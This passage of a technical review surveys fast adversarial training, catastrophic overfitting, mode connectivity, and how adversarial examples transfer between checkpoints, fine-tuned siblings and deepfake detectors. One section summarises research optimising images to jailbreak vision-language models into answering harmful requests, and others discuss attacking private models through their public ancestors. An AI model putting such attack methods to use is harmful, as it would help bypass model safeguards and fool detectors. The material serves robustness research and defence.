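|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | 93.18% | 22.30% | 435 min |
| PGD-10 | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 min |
| ATTA-1 | 85.71% | 50.96% | 134 min |
| ATTA-10 | 83.80% | 54.33% | 690 min |

ATTA-1 was more robust than PGD-10 training and took a fifteenth of the time, but only part of this saving came from reusing perturbations. ATTA-10 takes as many attack steps per image in each epoch as PGD-10, yet it took only a third of the time, probably because it trained for fewer epochs. ATTA ran for 40 epochs, while the PGD baselines used their original code and recommended settings. Going from ten attack steps to one cut the time by another factor of five, from 690 minutes to 134.

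On MNIST, ATTA-1 reached 96.31% accuracy under a PGD-40 attack after 297 seconds of training, while PGD-40 training took 3,933 seconds to reach 96.21%. PGD-1 training reached only 15.82%, but it moved each pixel by only 0.01, a thirtieth of the perturbation budget, so the network never trained on anything close to a full-strength attack. A single step that used the whole budget would have been a fairer comparison.

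Zheng and colleagues also trained ATTA-1 on CIFAR-10 without inverse augmentation, and its accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 50.96% to 42.55%. Removing the cropping and mirroring altogether gave 41.64%. Aligning the perturbations with the images therefore helped considerably. But even when the perturbations were almost never aligned, accuracy was still almost twice what PGD-1 training achieved. Some of that gain may come from the different training settings, and some from starting the attack at a strong perturbation, whether or not it fits the image.

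### ATTA under stronger attacks

These results date from 2019, and researchers have since adopted stronger tests. Zheng and colleagues' own additional attacks had already narrowed ATTA-1's lead over PGD-10 training. Under PGD-100, the lead fell from 3.9 percentage points to 1.4, with accuracies of 48.18% for ATTA-1 and 46.77% for PGD-10 training.

The standard test today is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and an attack that doesn't use gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein retested published defences, the accuracy of a PGD-trained network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. Accuracy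 also fell for networks trained with two fast methods that Zheng and colleagues had compared with ATTA, from 46.19% to 41.47% for Free and from 47.98% to 44.83% for YOPO.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) tested ATTA with AutoAttack. The table shows each method's accuracy under AutoAttack and training time on CIFAR-10 for a smaller network (ResNet-18) and a larger one (WRN-28-10). FGSM-RS uses the fast gradient sign method from a random start. ATAS is a later version of ATTA by Huang and colleagues.

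| Training method | ResNet-18 | Time | WRN-28-10 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 45.97% | 1.23 h | 51.27% | 8.49 h |
| FGSM-RS | 42.95% | 0.22 h | 0.00% | 1.67 h |
| ATTA | 42.51% | 0.30 h | 46.84% | 1.70 h |
| ATAS | 45.38% | 0.30 h | 48.72% | 1.63 h |

PGD-10 training was now more robust than ATTA by three to four points. It also led by three to four points under a ten-step PGD attack, so the stronger attack isn't the main reason for its lead. The original PGD-10 baseline was probably weak because of its training settings. Such settings can matter a lot. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack for a PGD-trained ResNet-18, and 50.49% for one also trained with weight averaging.

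The time saving held up better. On the larger network, ATTA trained five times as fast as PGD-10, the same speedup the original results gave for taking one attack step instead of ten.

Reusing perturbations (ATTA) had no advantage over a single long step from a random start (FGSM-RS) on the smaller network. On the larger one, FGSM-RS lost all its robustness, but ATTA did not. ATTA also beat FGSM-RS on ImageNet, by 36.08% to 33.28%, using ResNet-18 and a budget of 2/255.

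### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM-RS underwent catastrophic overfitting on the larger network, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks while its accuracy under the one-step attack rises sharply. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this from robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines gradually.

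Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, linked the collapse to the success rate of the training attack. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain one-step attacks, the attack suddenly stopped fooling the network at epoch 20, or at epoch 74 with a random start. In both cases robustness to PGD-10 collapsed at the same time. Training with two-step PGD didn't collapse within 110 epochs. The second step starts from an image that has already been attacked, so they wondered whether a stored perturbation could replace the first step.

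Huang and colleagues found that some images are more likely to cause the collapse than others. They sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by the average size of their input gradient and trained networks on different parts of the dataset. As they increased the attack's step size, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. On these images, the loss peaked in the middle of the allowed region, so the network had learned to resist attacks that reach the edge but not smaller perturbations.

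ATAS therefore keeps ATTA's stored perturbations but gives each image its own step size, which is smaller if the image's recent gradients were large. The attack already computes the gradient, so this takes almost no extra time. ATAS improved on ATTA by 2.9 points on ResNet-18 and 1.9 on WRN-28-10.

### Starting from earlier perturbations

Jia and colleagues tried three ways of starting a one-step attack from an earlier perturbation, an approach they call prior-guided initialisation:

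- The previous-batch version uses perturbations from the batch before, which belong to different images.
- The previous-epoch version uses the same image's perturbation from the epoch before, as ATTA does.
- The momentum version also combines the image's gradient signs from all earlier epochs.

They could add a regulariser that penalises differences between the network's outputs on the starting image and on the fully attacked image. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The first number in each cell is for the best checkpoint and the second is for the last.

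| Attack starts from | Without regulariser | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 37.07% / 0.00% | 46.80% / 46.80% |
| Previous batch | 43.30% / 42.08% | 47.47% / 47.17% |
| Previous epoch | 43.39% / 42.84% | 47.94% / 46.83% |
| Momentum | 43.99% / 43.26% | 49.00% / 49.00% |

Starting from any earlier perturbation was enough to prevent the collapse, and so was the regulariser on its own. Without the regulariser, reusing perturbations took no more time than a random start. Adding the regulariser increased training time from 51 to 73 minutes.

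Perturbations from other images did almost as well as those from the same image. At the best checkpoint without the regulariser, the difference was 0.09 points. If the method worked because an image's adversarial example transfers to the next epoch, perturbations from other images should have done much worse. The difference would also be small if cropping had misaligned the stored perturbations with their images, which is the problem that inverse augmentation solves.

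The differences between the rows may not mean much. According to the formulas in the paper, the momentum version is the same as the previous-epoch version. The current gradient sign at each pixel counts as 1 or −1, and the method multiplies the total from earlier epochs by 0.3 each time. The earlier epochs can therefore contribute at most 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + …, or about 0.43, which cannot change the sign, so both versions take the same step from the same start. The gap between their best results, 0.6 points without the regulariser and 1.1 with it, must come from chance or from details that the formulas leave out. This gap is larger than the one between matched and unmatched perturbations.

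The paper also includes a proof meant to explain why these starts help. It assumes that the attack ends within a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon$ from where it started. But a step that changes each of the 3,072 numbers in an image by a tenth of $\varepsilon$ covers a distance of 5.5$\varepsilon$, so the proof has little relevance to the attacks in the experiments.

A follow-up, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gave past perturbations more or less influence depending on how well they had worked. It also averaged the parameters of past models. A plain average helped only a little, which the paper attributed to non-robust parameters from parts of the training run.

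Pan and Yao compared more than twenty fast methods under the same training settings. They included FGSM-PGI, the method of Jia and colleagues, but not ATTA. The table compares FGSM-PGI with FGSM-UAP, which starts from universal perturbations (patterns that work on many images), and with PGD training that averages the weights. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Time, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet | Memory, Tiny-ImageNet |
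|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 s | 19.77% | 4.56 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 2,647 s | 19.55% | 18.57 GB |
| FGSM-UAP | 49.44% | 2,552 s | 18.90% | 4.58 GB |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09% | 1,902 s | 16.33% | 4.56 GB |

FGSM-PGI came within 0.6 points of PGD training on CIFAR-10 and took less than 40% as long. FGSM-UAP did nearly as well, although its starting perturbations aren't specific to each image. Together with the results for the previous-batch version, this suggests that most of the benefit comes from starting at a strong perturbation, and only a small part from reusing what worked on a particular image.

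ATTA-1 seems to depend more on matching, since it lost 8.4 points without inverse augmentation. Its attack step covers only half the budget, so more of the final perturbation has to come from the stored one.

Storing a perturbation for every image also takes memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI needed four times as much as the other methods in the table. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues cut the storage by a factor of 49 by shrinking each perturbation from 224 × 224 pixels to 32 × 32 and enlarging it again in the next epoch. ATTA still did better than FGSM-RS with these blurred copies, so perturbations can be useful without their full detail.

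### A collapse within a quarter of an epoch

Catastrophic overfitting is also a problem for the explanation behind this method, because the decision boundary can move a long way between checkpoints very close in training. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain one-step attacks and saved the weights every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the one-step and PGD-10 attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0. In a rerun with checkpoints every 25 batches, the collapse took 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch.

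For at least a third of the images, then, the boundary moved within PGD-10's reach in about a quarter of an epoch. Pan didn't test whether adversarial examples made before the collapse still worked afterwards. They might well have failed even though the boundary was closer, because the network had become better at resisting the one-step attack and at classifying ordinary images.

Pan then interpolated linearly from the running average of the weights, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the way, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness, mostly after the first 60–80% of the path. Equal steps in parameter space therefore had very different effects on the boundary at different points on the line. Pan measured training loss and robustness along these paths but not their length, so it isn't clear how the distance between the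 two sets of weights compares with the distance between ordinary neighbouring checkpoints.

According to Pan, the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift. The argument for why the running average resists this drift is informal and assumes that the drift has no preferred direction. Pan acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain one-step training, where resetting the weights to their average doesn't prevent the collapse.

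*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) argues instead that a collapsed network's perturbations contain patterns that reveal the correct class, so the network can identify the class from the perturbation rather than the image. If this is right, older perturbations and ones from other images may help because they make these patterns less reliable. The 2025 study of cross-class features reports that a collapsed network has also lost almost all the features that different classes share. All three accounts could be true, since these two describe what the network learns and Pan describes how its weights reach that state.

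*SORA* (2026) lists many other remedies, including more random noise at the start of the attack and regularisers that keep input gradients aligned. Pan's method starts each attack from fresh noise instead of storing perturbations, and uses a regulariser that keeps the network's outputs on ordinary and attacked images similar. If robustness on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value, the method replaces the weights with their running average.

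On CIFAR-10 this reached 50.45% under AutoAttack, slightly more than FGSM-PGI and about the same as PGD training with averaging. None of its four runs collapsed, whereas two of four did without the reset. However, the method is sensitive to when the reset happens. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by an epoch, and the final accuracy was 7.94% instead of 50.61% because the average already included some of the collapsed weights.

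## How transfer fades with further training and fine-tuning

Two checkpoints a few epochs apart usually share most of their adversarial examples, but training can continue for much longer, and developers often fine-tune a finished model for a new task. If transfer depended only on how far the parameters had moved, it should fade steadily as they moved further. Zheng and colleagues covered only three epochs, which is too few to show this.

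In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared models over whole training runs. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies from 64% to 90%. For pairs of models, they measured the angle between the parameter vectors and the share of images the models classified differently.

Checkpoints from the same run mostly agreed in their predictions, even when their parameters were far apart. Runs from different random starts reached similar accuracy but disagreed much more, and their parameter vectors were nearly perpendicular. The angle alone doesn't mean much, because random vectors with this many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and reordering the hidden units could have the same effect.

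The disagreement is more informative, but it depends on accuracy. With ten classes, two models with 64% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would disagree on about 58% of images, while two with 90% accuracy would disagree on about 19%. Fort and colleagues therefore divide the disagreement by the error rate when they compare models of different accuracy.

The same CIFAR-10 networks were also tested on photographs of house numbers, which don't belong to any of the ten classes. Predicted probabilities differed more between models from separate runs (a score of 0.384) than between checkpoints from a single run (0.153) or between models made by moving a trained network's parameters in random directions (0.155). Models from one run therefore also behave more alike on images unlike any they trained on. This is encouraging for transfer, since an attack also moves images away from the training data, but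 house numbers are not adversarial examples and none of these experiments measured transfer.

A shared history may therefore matter more than a small parameter distance. In most experiments the two go together, but *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) includes one case where they barely do. The study fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on several tasks, including clip-art pictures and chest X-rays, and trained other networks on the same tasks from random weights. The table gives the parameter distance between pairs of models and, for the X-ray models, the similarity of their internal features, measured by centred kernel alignment, which ignores the order of the units.

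| Pair of models | Distance, clip art | Distance, X-rays | Similarity of early features, X-rays | Similarity of late features, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned models | 178 | 200 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Two models trained from random weights | 822 | 255 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| A fine-tuned model and its pretrained ancestor | 157 | 237 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

On clip art, the fine-tuned models were much closer together in parameter space than the models trained from random weights. On X-rays, they were only about a fifth closer, yet their early features were roughly 90 times as similar. The fine-tuned models also had more mistakes in common. Parameter distance can't easily explain so large a difference in feature similarity, but the fact that the fine-tuned models started from the same pretrained weights can.

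### Linear mode connectivity

Researchers often test for a shared history by following a straight line from one model's parameters to another's and checking whether the models along the way still work. If $E(\theta)$ is the share of images that a model with parameters $\theta$ misclassifies, the height of the error barrier between two models is

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}E\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1+\alpha\theta_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(E(\theta_1)+E(\theta_2)\big)$$

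If both models misclassify 8% of images and the worst model on the line between them misclassifies 60%, the barrier is 52 percentage points. When the barrier is close to zero, the two models are linearly mode connected. A "mode" is a solution that training can settle into. *Model Merging* (2026) defines the loss barrier the same way, but with loss instead of error.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used this test to find out how much training two models need to share. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with the images ordered and augmented differently for each. They then measured the barrier between the finished copies, counting anything below 2 points as no barrier.

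When the copies separated at the random start, the models between them did no better than guessing, except for a small network trained on MNIST. A common random start was therefore not enough, but the copies needed only a short period of shared training before separating, as the table shows.

| Network and dataset | Shared training needed | Test error at the split | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|
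| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% | 33% | 22% |

A later split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could by itself explain the lower barrier. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by restarting the learning rate schedule and training the copies for the full length after the split. The barrier was the same, which rules out this explanation for those networks.

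The connected copies were still far apart. The distance between two ResNet-20 copies that split after 3% of training was more than half the distance between a network's random initial parameters and its final ones. Later splits produced smaller distances, but the distance didn't drop suddenly at the split point where the barrier disappeared, so distance alone couldn't show whether two copies were connected.

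Pretraining gives fine-tuned models the shared history they need to be linearly connected. Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, but clear barriers between models trained from the same random weights. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still lists only two usual ways to get a linear connection: shared early training, or reordering one model's units to match the other's.

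### What a straight path implies for the boundary

Linear mode connectivity between two models doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples transfer between them, because researchers measure the barrier on ordinary images. In the earlier two-pixel example, both models and every model on the line between them give the same margin on each ordinary image, so the barrier is zero. Yet an attack on one model raises the other's margin.

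A barrier also doesn't prove that two boundaries differ. In the earlier network $a_1\mathrm{relu}(w_1x)+a_2\mathrm{relu}(w_2x)$, swapping the units turned (1, 2, 3, −1) into (3, −1, 1, 2), and both versions output 3 at $x=-1$. The network halfway between them has parameters (2, 0.5, 2, 0.5) and outputs 0 there. The two versions compute the same function, so every adversarial example for one fools the other, even though the straight path between them passes through a different function.

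Frankle and colleagues also counted how many images the two finished copies classified differently. In unpruned networks, this number was about the same whether the copies had separated early or late, and it was unrelated to the barrier. But in networks with most of their weights removed, the number fell when the barrier disappeared. For ResNet-20, it fell from about 1,100 test images to about 350, more than the improvement in accuracy could explain.

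This limits what one can conclude from Fort and colleagues, who compared checkpoints along a single path, where each later model developed directly from an earlier one. Copies that separate and then train on different batches can disagree about as much as if they had separated at the start. "Shared history" can therefore mean that one model developed from the other or that both developed from the same earlier model. In the second case, the experiments give little reason to expect closely matching boundaries.

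According to *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024), wherever researchers have found linear mode connectivity, they have also found a stronger property. In each layer, the features of a model on the line between two models are close to a weighted average of those two models' features. If this also held for the scores on attacked images, an example that fooled both models into predicting the same wrong class would fool every model between them. But an example made on one of the two models might still not fool the other.

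The lack of a linear connection between a fine-tuned model and its ancestor can be a sign that attacks will not transfer between them. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports experiments with images that contain an artificial cue to the correct label. Fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate kept the model linearly connected to its ancestor on these images. A large learning rate broke the connection, and the fine-tuned model then ignored the cue while its ancestor still relied on it. An attack that fooled the ancestor by altering the cue would probably fail on the fine-tuned model.

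*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that even language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can end up in a few separate regions of parameter space, and that models in different regions generalise differently to unfamiliar text. A search for a reordering of units that would explain the separation found none.

### Later checkpoints of a vision-language model

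Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, directly measured how transfer fades with further training. A vision-language model takes text and images as input and answers in text. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to carry out harmful requests. The researchers optimised images to jailbreak one model, then tested them on others. A separate language model rated how harmful and helpful the answers were.

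One experiment attacked a model that had trained for one epoch, then tested the adversarial images on versions trained for 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs. The images worked best at 1.25 and 1.5 epochs, less well at 2, and barely at 3. In two other experiments, the target had the same initial parameters as the attacked model but a different training recipe. The table gives the approximate ratings.

| Target model | Rating without the attack | Rating under the attack |
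|---|---|---|
| The attacked model itself, after 1 epoch | 30% | 87.5% |
| Same model after 3 epochs | 30% | 40% |
| Same start, extra training data | 15% | 40–60% |
| Same start, training in two stages | – | No transfer |

The images raised the rating by 57.5 points on the attacked model but by only 10 points, about a sixth as much, on the three-epoch model. This decline is much steeper than one would expect from the results on neighbouring epochs of image classifiers.

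It also shows that a shared history isn't enough to preserve transfer. The three-epoch model had gone through all of the attacked model's training, while the models with extra data shared only its starting point and part of its data. Yet the images kept between a third and three-fifths of their effect on the models with extra data. The amount of training since the two models separated probably also matters, and two more epochs may have changed the model more than the extra data did. The comparison is rough because the ratings without an attack differed between the experiments.

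The complete failure on the two-stage model is harder to explain. These systems join an image network to a language model with a small connecting network. One-stage training adjusts the connector and the language model together, while two-stage training adjusts the connector alone first and then both. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the first stage in effect gives the connector different starting parameters, so that the language model receives the image in a different form. If so, a difference in a small part of a network can determine whether an attack transfers, even though it would barely change a distance measured over all the parameters.

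Their wider results fit this suggestion. Across more than 40 models, images optimised on one model had almost no effect on others, even when the two models shared an image network or a language model. Transfer appeared only between models they call "highly similar", a term they admit they have no mathematical definition for. They also conclude that continued training changes a model's internal representations in ways that undermine transfer. This is plausible, but they measured the models' answers rather than their representations.

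### Why a specific goal fades faster

These attacks must produce a specific result, whereas an ordinary adversarial example succeeds if it causes any wrong classification. Because their goal is much more demanding, much smaller differences between the source and target models can stop them from transferring.

Suppose the source model gives an adversarial picture of a cat scores of 3.0 for "cat", 6.0 for "fox" and 5.0 for "dog". After more training, the scores on the same picture are 3.5, 5.2 and 5.6. The margin has only gone from −3.0 to −2.1, so the model still misclassifies the picture. But if the attacker wanted the model to predict "fox", the attack has failed, because "fox" led "dog" by 1.0 before and now trails it by 0.4.

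On the same set of examples, the success rate for causing a chosen wrong label cannot exceed the rate for causing any wrong label. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), which studies attacks on models built from public image networks, uses the stricter measure, counting only the chosen label as a success.

Transfer has more conditions to meet when the output is a text answer, because the model produces it one token at a time. If each of 50 choices had a 99% probability of staying the same after more training, and the choices were independent, the whole answer would stay the same 61% of the time. At 95% per choice, it would stay the same 8% of the time. This calculation overstates the difficulty, because an answer can serve the same purpose in different words, and the first few words may determine whether the model refuses. But the images also had to work for many different requests,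 which gave them more chances to fail.

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture a different explanation. An image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers that an attack can adjust, so a great many images may work on one model while only a few also work on others. The number of adjustable values alone probably doesn't explain this, since attacks on ordinary photo classifiers can also change more than 100,000 numbers and often transfer.

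This experiment does not separate the effect of the attack's goal from the effect of the model type. A test that does could use a single image classifier, attacking its earliest checkpoint once for any wrong label and once for a chosen one, with the same budget and number of steps, and then trying both sets of adversarial examples on later checkpoints. If transfer fades faster for a specific goal, the gap between the two success rates, each divided by its value on the earliest checkpoint, should widen with every epoch.

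### Fine-tuned models with a common ancestor

Fine-tuning can leave most of a pretrained network unchanged. Developers often keep the network as it is, use it to turn each image into a list of features $h(x)$, and train only a new final layer. With two classes, the margin of such a model is $w\cdot h(x)+b$, where $w$ and $b$ are the parameters of the new layer. If an attacker changes the image from $x$ to $x'$ to fool a sibling with the same frozen network, the target's margin changes by exactly

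$$w_T\cdot\big(h(x')-h(x)\big)$$

The attack changes the features by the same amount in both models, so the models can differ only in how they weight that change. Suppose the attack lowers two features by 2 and 1.5. A source model with weights (1, 1) loses 3.5 from its margin, and a target model with weights (0.8, 1.3) loses 3.55. A target with weights (1, −1) would lose only 0.5, but two models trained on similar tasks probably wouldn't weight the features so differently.

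When developers fine-tune the whole network, $h$ changes too, so an attack may no longer move the features in the same way. In Neyshabur and colleagues' X-ray models, similarity to the pretrained model fell from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last group of layers. Attacks that depend on early features should therefore transfer better after full fine-tuning than those that depend on late ones.

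In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of fine-tuning. They made 352 image classifiers from 21 public pretrained networks, using four datasets and training either the whole network or only one or three new final layers. They then attacked each classifier with adversarial examples made on others that came from the same pretrained network, which gave about 20,000 comparisons.

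Attacks transferred to models with only new final layers almost as well as a direct attack on the target worked. Transfer to fully fine-tuned models was much weaker, and anything else the attacker knew about their training hardly helped. Overall, using a source with a different kind of fine-tuning from the target reduced attack success most, followed by training the source on a different dataset, while the number of new layers made little difference. The pattern was the same for targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong label, but this doesn't show that transfer fades equally fast for targeted and untargeted attacks.

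The researchers also attacked the public ancestor, by changing its internal features instead of a classifier's output. They conclude that having the ancestor's parameters helps an attacker at least as much as knowing everything about the target's training but not its parameters. However, the models that represented this well-informed attacker came from the same ancestor as the targets, so the experiment compared attacking the ancestor with attacking a sibling trained almost identically to the target. It found that the ancestor was about as good a source of adversarial examples as the sibling.

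Some of the other comparisons are less impressive than they sound. Arakelyan and colleagues report that attacks crafted on the ancestor beat a strong attack that only queries the target, but they allowed that attack only ten queries per image, and by their own account such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. Their transfer rate also counts images that the target misclassified before the attack.

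There is less evidence on language models. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that jailbreaks made on a pretrained language model can also work on its fine-tuned versions, but it is unclear how the length of pretraining affects this. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), the longer a model had pretrained, the better its fine-tuned copies were connected to one another. After 6,250 pretraining steps, performance no longer dropped along the line between two fully fine-tuned copies. But Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning at a given learning rate damages a model's original predictions more when the model has been pretrained for longer. Longer pretraining could therefore make fine-tuned copies more similar to one another but less similar to the pretrained model. In that case, attacks on a fine-tuned copy would transfer better from another fine-tuned copy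 than from the pretrained model.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

The most systematic comparison of what source and target need to have in common is *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, September 2026). Mamede, Neto and Sequeira trained 60 classifiers to tell real pictures of faces from ones that AI had altered or generated, one for each combination of six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images.

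They altered 2,000 fake images to make each detector (the source) classify them as real, with a budget of 8/255. They used two attacks, AutoAttack and a version of Carlini–Wagner called CW-EOT. CW-EOT aims to push an image to a set depth beyond the source's decision boundary, and the altered image must still fool the source when slightly rotated, shifted or resized. They then tested every altered image on the other 59 detectors, counting only images that the target had classified correctly before the attack. Both attacks almost always succeeded on the source. On a different detector, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.5%.

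The table shows how much each shared property matters for transfer. Each figure is the difference in transfer, in percentage points, between pairs of detectors that share the property and pairs that don't, with the other properties held fixed.

| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
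| Broad type of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Under CW-EOT, shared pretraining made the largest difference. Mamede and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning doesn't erase the sensitivities a detector inherits from pretraining.

But "shared pretraining" here means the same pretraining task and data, not the same pretrained parameters. Six architectures and five sets of training images give 870 source-target pairs, and in 750 of them the two detectors have different architectures. These detectors can't have inherited their parameters from the same network, and the parameter distance between them is undefined. Most of the evidence for the pretraining effect therefore comes from models that learned separately from the same images, so it supports the influence of data more strongly than that of inherited parameters.

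Pairs of detectors that share both an architecture and a kind of pretraining are the closest match to fine-tuned siblings. The four comparisons don't isolate these pairs, although the published results for every pair could be used to do so. If the two effects added up, adversarial examples would transfer about 32 to 35 points better between such pairs than between pairs that share neither.

The results also depended on the attack. Sharing an architecture mattered most under AutoAttack, while sharing pretraining and training images mattered most under CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different kinds of similarity. The depth of CW-EOT and its random transformations may also remove details specific to the source's architecture, as averaging did in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once, so they couldn't check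 how much the results vary with the random start.

### A private model with a public ancestor

Researchers who study attacks on a private model through its public ancestor often assume that these attacks remain effective. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), for example, assumes that some attacks on a public image network also work on any classifier built on it, even after fine-tuning.

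In the measurements, attacks made on an ancestor model transfer best to a private model when the owner trains only new final layers. Fine-tuning the whole network weakens transfer considerably, and long further training can weaken it more, especially if the attacker needs one particular response. Weaker transfer does not make the private model robust. An attack made on the ancestor may fail because its direction no longer suits the private model, while an attack made on a closer relative still works.

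Keeping the ancestor's identity secret also gives only limited protection. Mamede and colleagues calculated the share of images for which at least one source would have worked, leaving out sources that shared the target's architecture or had trained on all of its fake images. This share averaged 64.5% across both attacks. That is an upper limit, because an attacker who gets no feedback can't know which source to use for which image. But it is nine times AutoAttack's average from a single source, so a few failed transfer attacks are poor evidence that a private model is safe.

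The owner of a model fine-tuned from a public ancestor usually can't change how the ancestor was pretrained, but has the ancestor's parameters and full control over the fine-tuning. Before release, the owner can therefore test, as an attacker would, whether adversarial examples made on the ancestor and several differently fine-tuned siblings fool the model. Mamede and colleagues also propose testing whether more robust pretraining would reduce transfer to descendant models, which would protect owners who can train only the final layers.

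## Why separately trained models share adversarial examples

Adversarial examples also transfer between networks trained separately, and the distance between their parameters can't explain this. For example, the earlier network with two hidden units and parameters $(1,2,3,-1)$ is at a distance of 0.2 from a second network with parameters $(1.1,2.1,2.9,-1.1)$. Swapping the second network's hidden units raises the distance to about 5.1 without changing its function, so the same adversarial examples fool it. If 60% of the examples made on the first network transferred to the second before the swap, 60% would still transfer afterward.

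Random initialisation draws the weights of every unit in a layer from the same distribution, so training is as likely to end with the units in one order as in any other. The distance between the parameters of two separately trained models therefore depends partly on the order of their units, which doesn't affect their predictions.

Matching up the units first would remove differences due to their order, but it only works for networks with the same architecture. A logistic regression for MNIST has 7,850 parameters, while a single layer of 300 units that takes the same images as input has 235,500, so the distance between their parameters is undefined. Adversarial examples can transfer even when there is no such distance, since Katzir and Elovici's examples also fooled random forests, which have no weights.

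What two such models can have in common is the function they compute, and in particular where its decision boundary lies.

### The gap between two boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST and measured how far apart their boundaries were. They started at a test image and moved in a straight line until the model's prediction changed. They did this in three directions:

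- legitimate, towards the nearest test image of another class
- adversarial, towards an adversarial example made on the source model
- random, towards a random input that the source model assigns to another class

If the source model's prediction changes after a distance $r_S$ and the target model's changes after $r_T$ along the same line, the gap between the two boundaries along that line is $|r_S-r_T|$.

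For most combinations of models and directions, the average gap between the models' boundaries was smaller than the average distance from the image to the source model's boundary. In the legitimate direction, for example, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 from the image, and the other models' boundaries lay within 1 of it. Models that detect Android malware gave similar results. The boundaries were close even in directions that no attacker had chosen.

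For two neural networks, the source's boundary was 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. The attack had a length of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly over the image, so it went far beyond both boundaries. An attack that stopped at 1.64 would often fall short of the target's boundary, which fits the 8% transfer rate that Katzir and Elovici found for minimal attacks on MNIST.

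The support vector machine was an exception. When it was the source model, the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger, probably because it learned a separate classifier for each digit, which changes the attacker's problem.

When the target was an adversarially trained network, the gap grew from 0.32 to 0.63. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training barely moves the boundary. This is not always true. Paiton and colleagues later measured CIFAR-10 networks in which adversarial training pushed the boundary five to ten times further away.

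### How many directions two models share

Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many different attacks two models have in common by counting mutually perpendicular directions that all fool the source, because a small gap along one line per image doesn't measure this. If moving the full length of the attack along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as necessary, any direction with at least a fifth of that effect also works. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 25 of them can each have a cosine of at least 0.2. In general, if the attack needs a fraction $\alpha$ of the maximum effect, there are at most $1/\alpha^2$ such directions, and they showed how to construct that many.

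The table gives results for two pairs of MNIST networks. The last two columns show how often a random mixture of the directions found for an image fooled each network.

| Type of network | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Mixtures that fool the source | Mixtures that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 99% | 89% |
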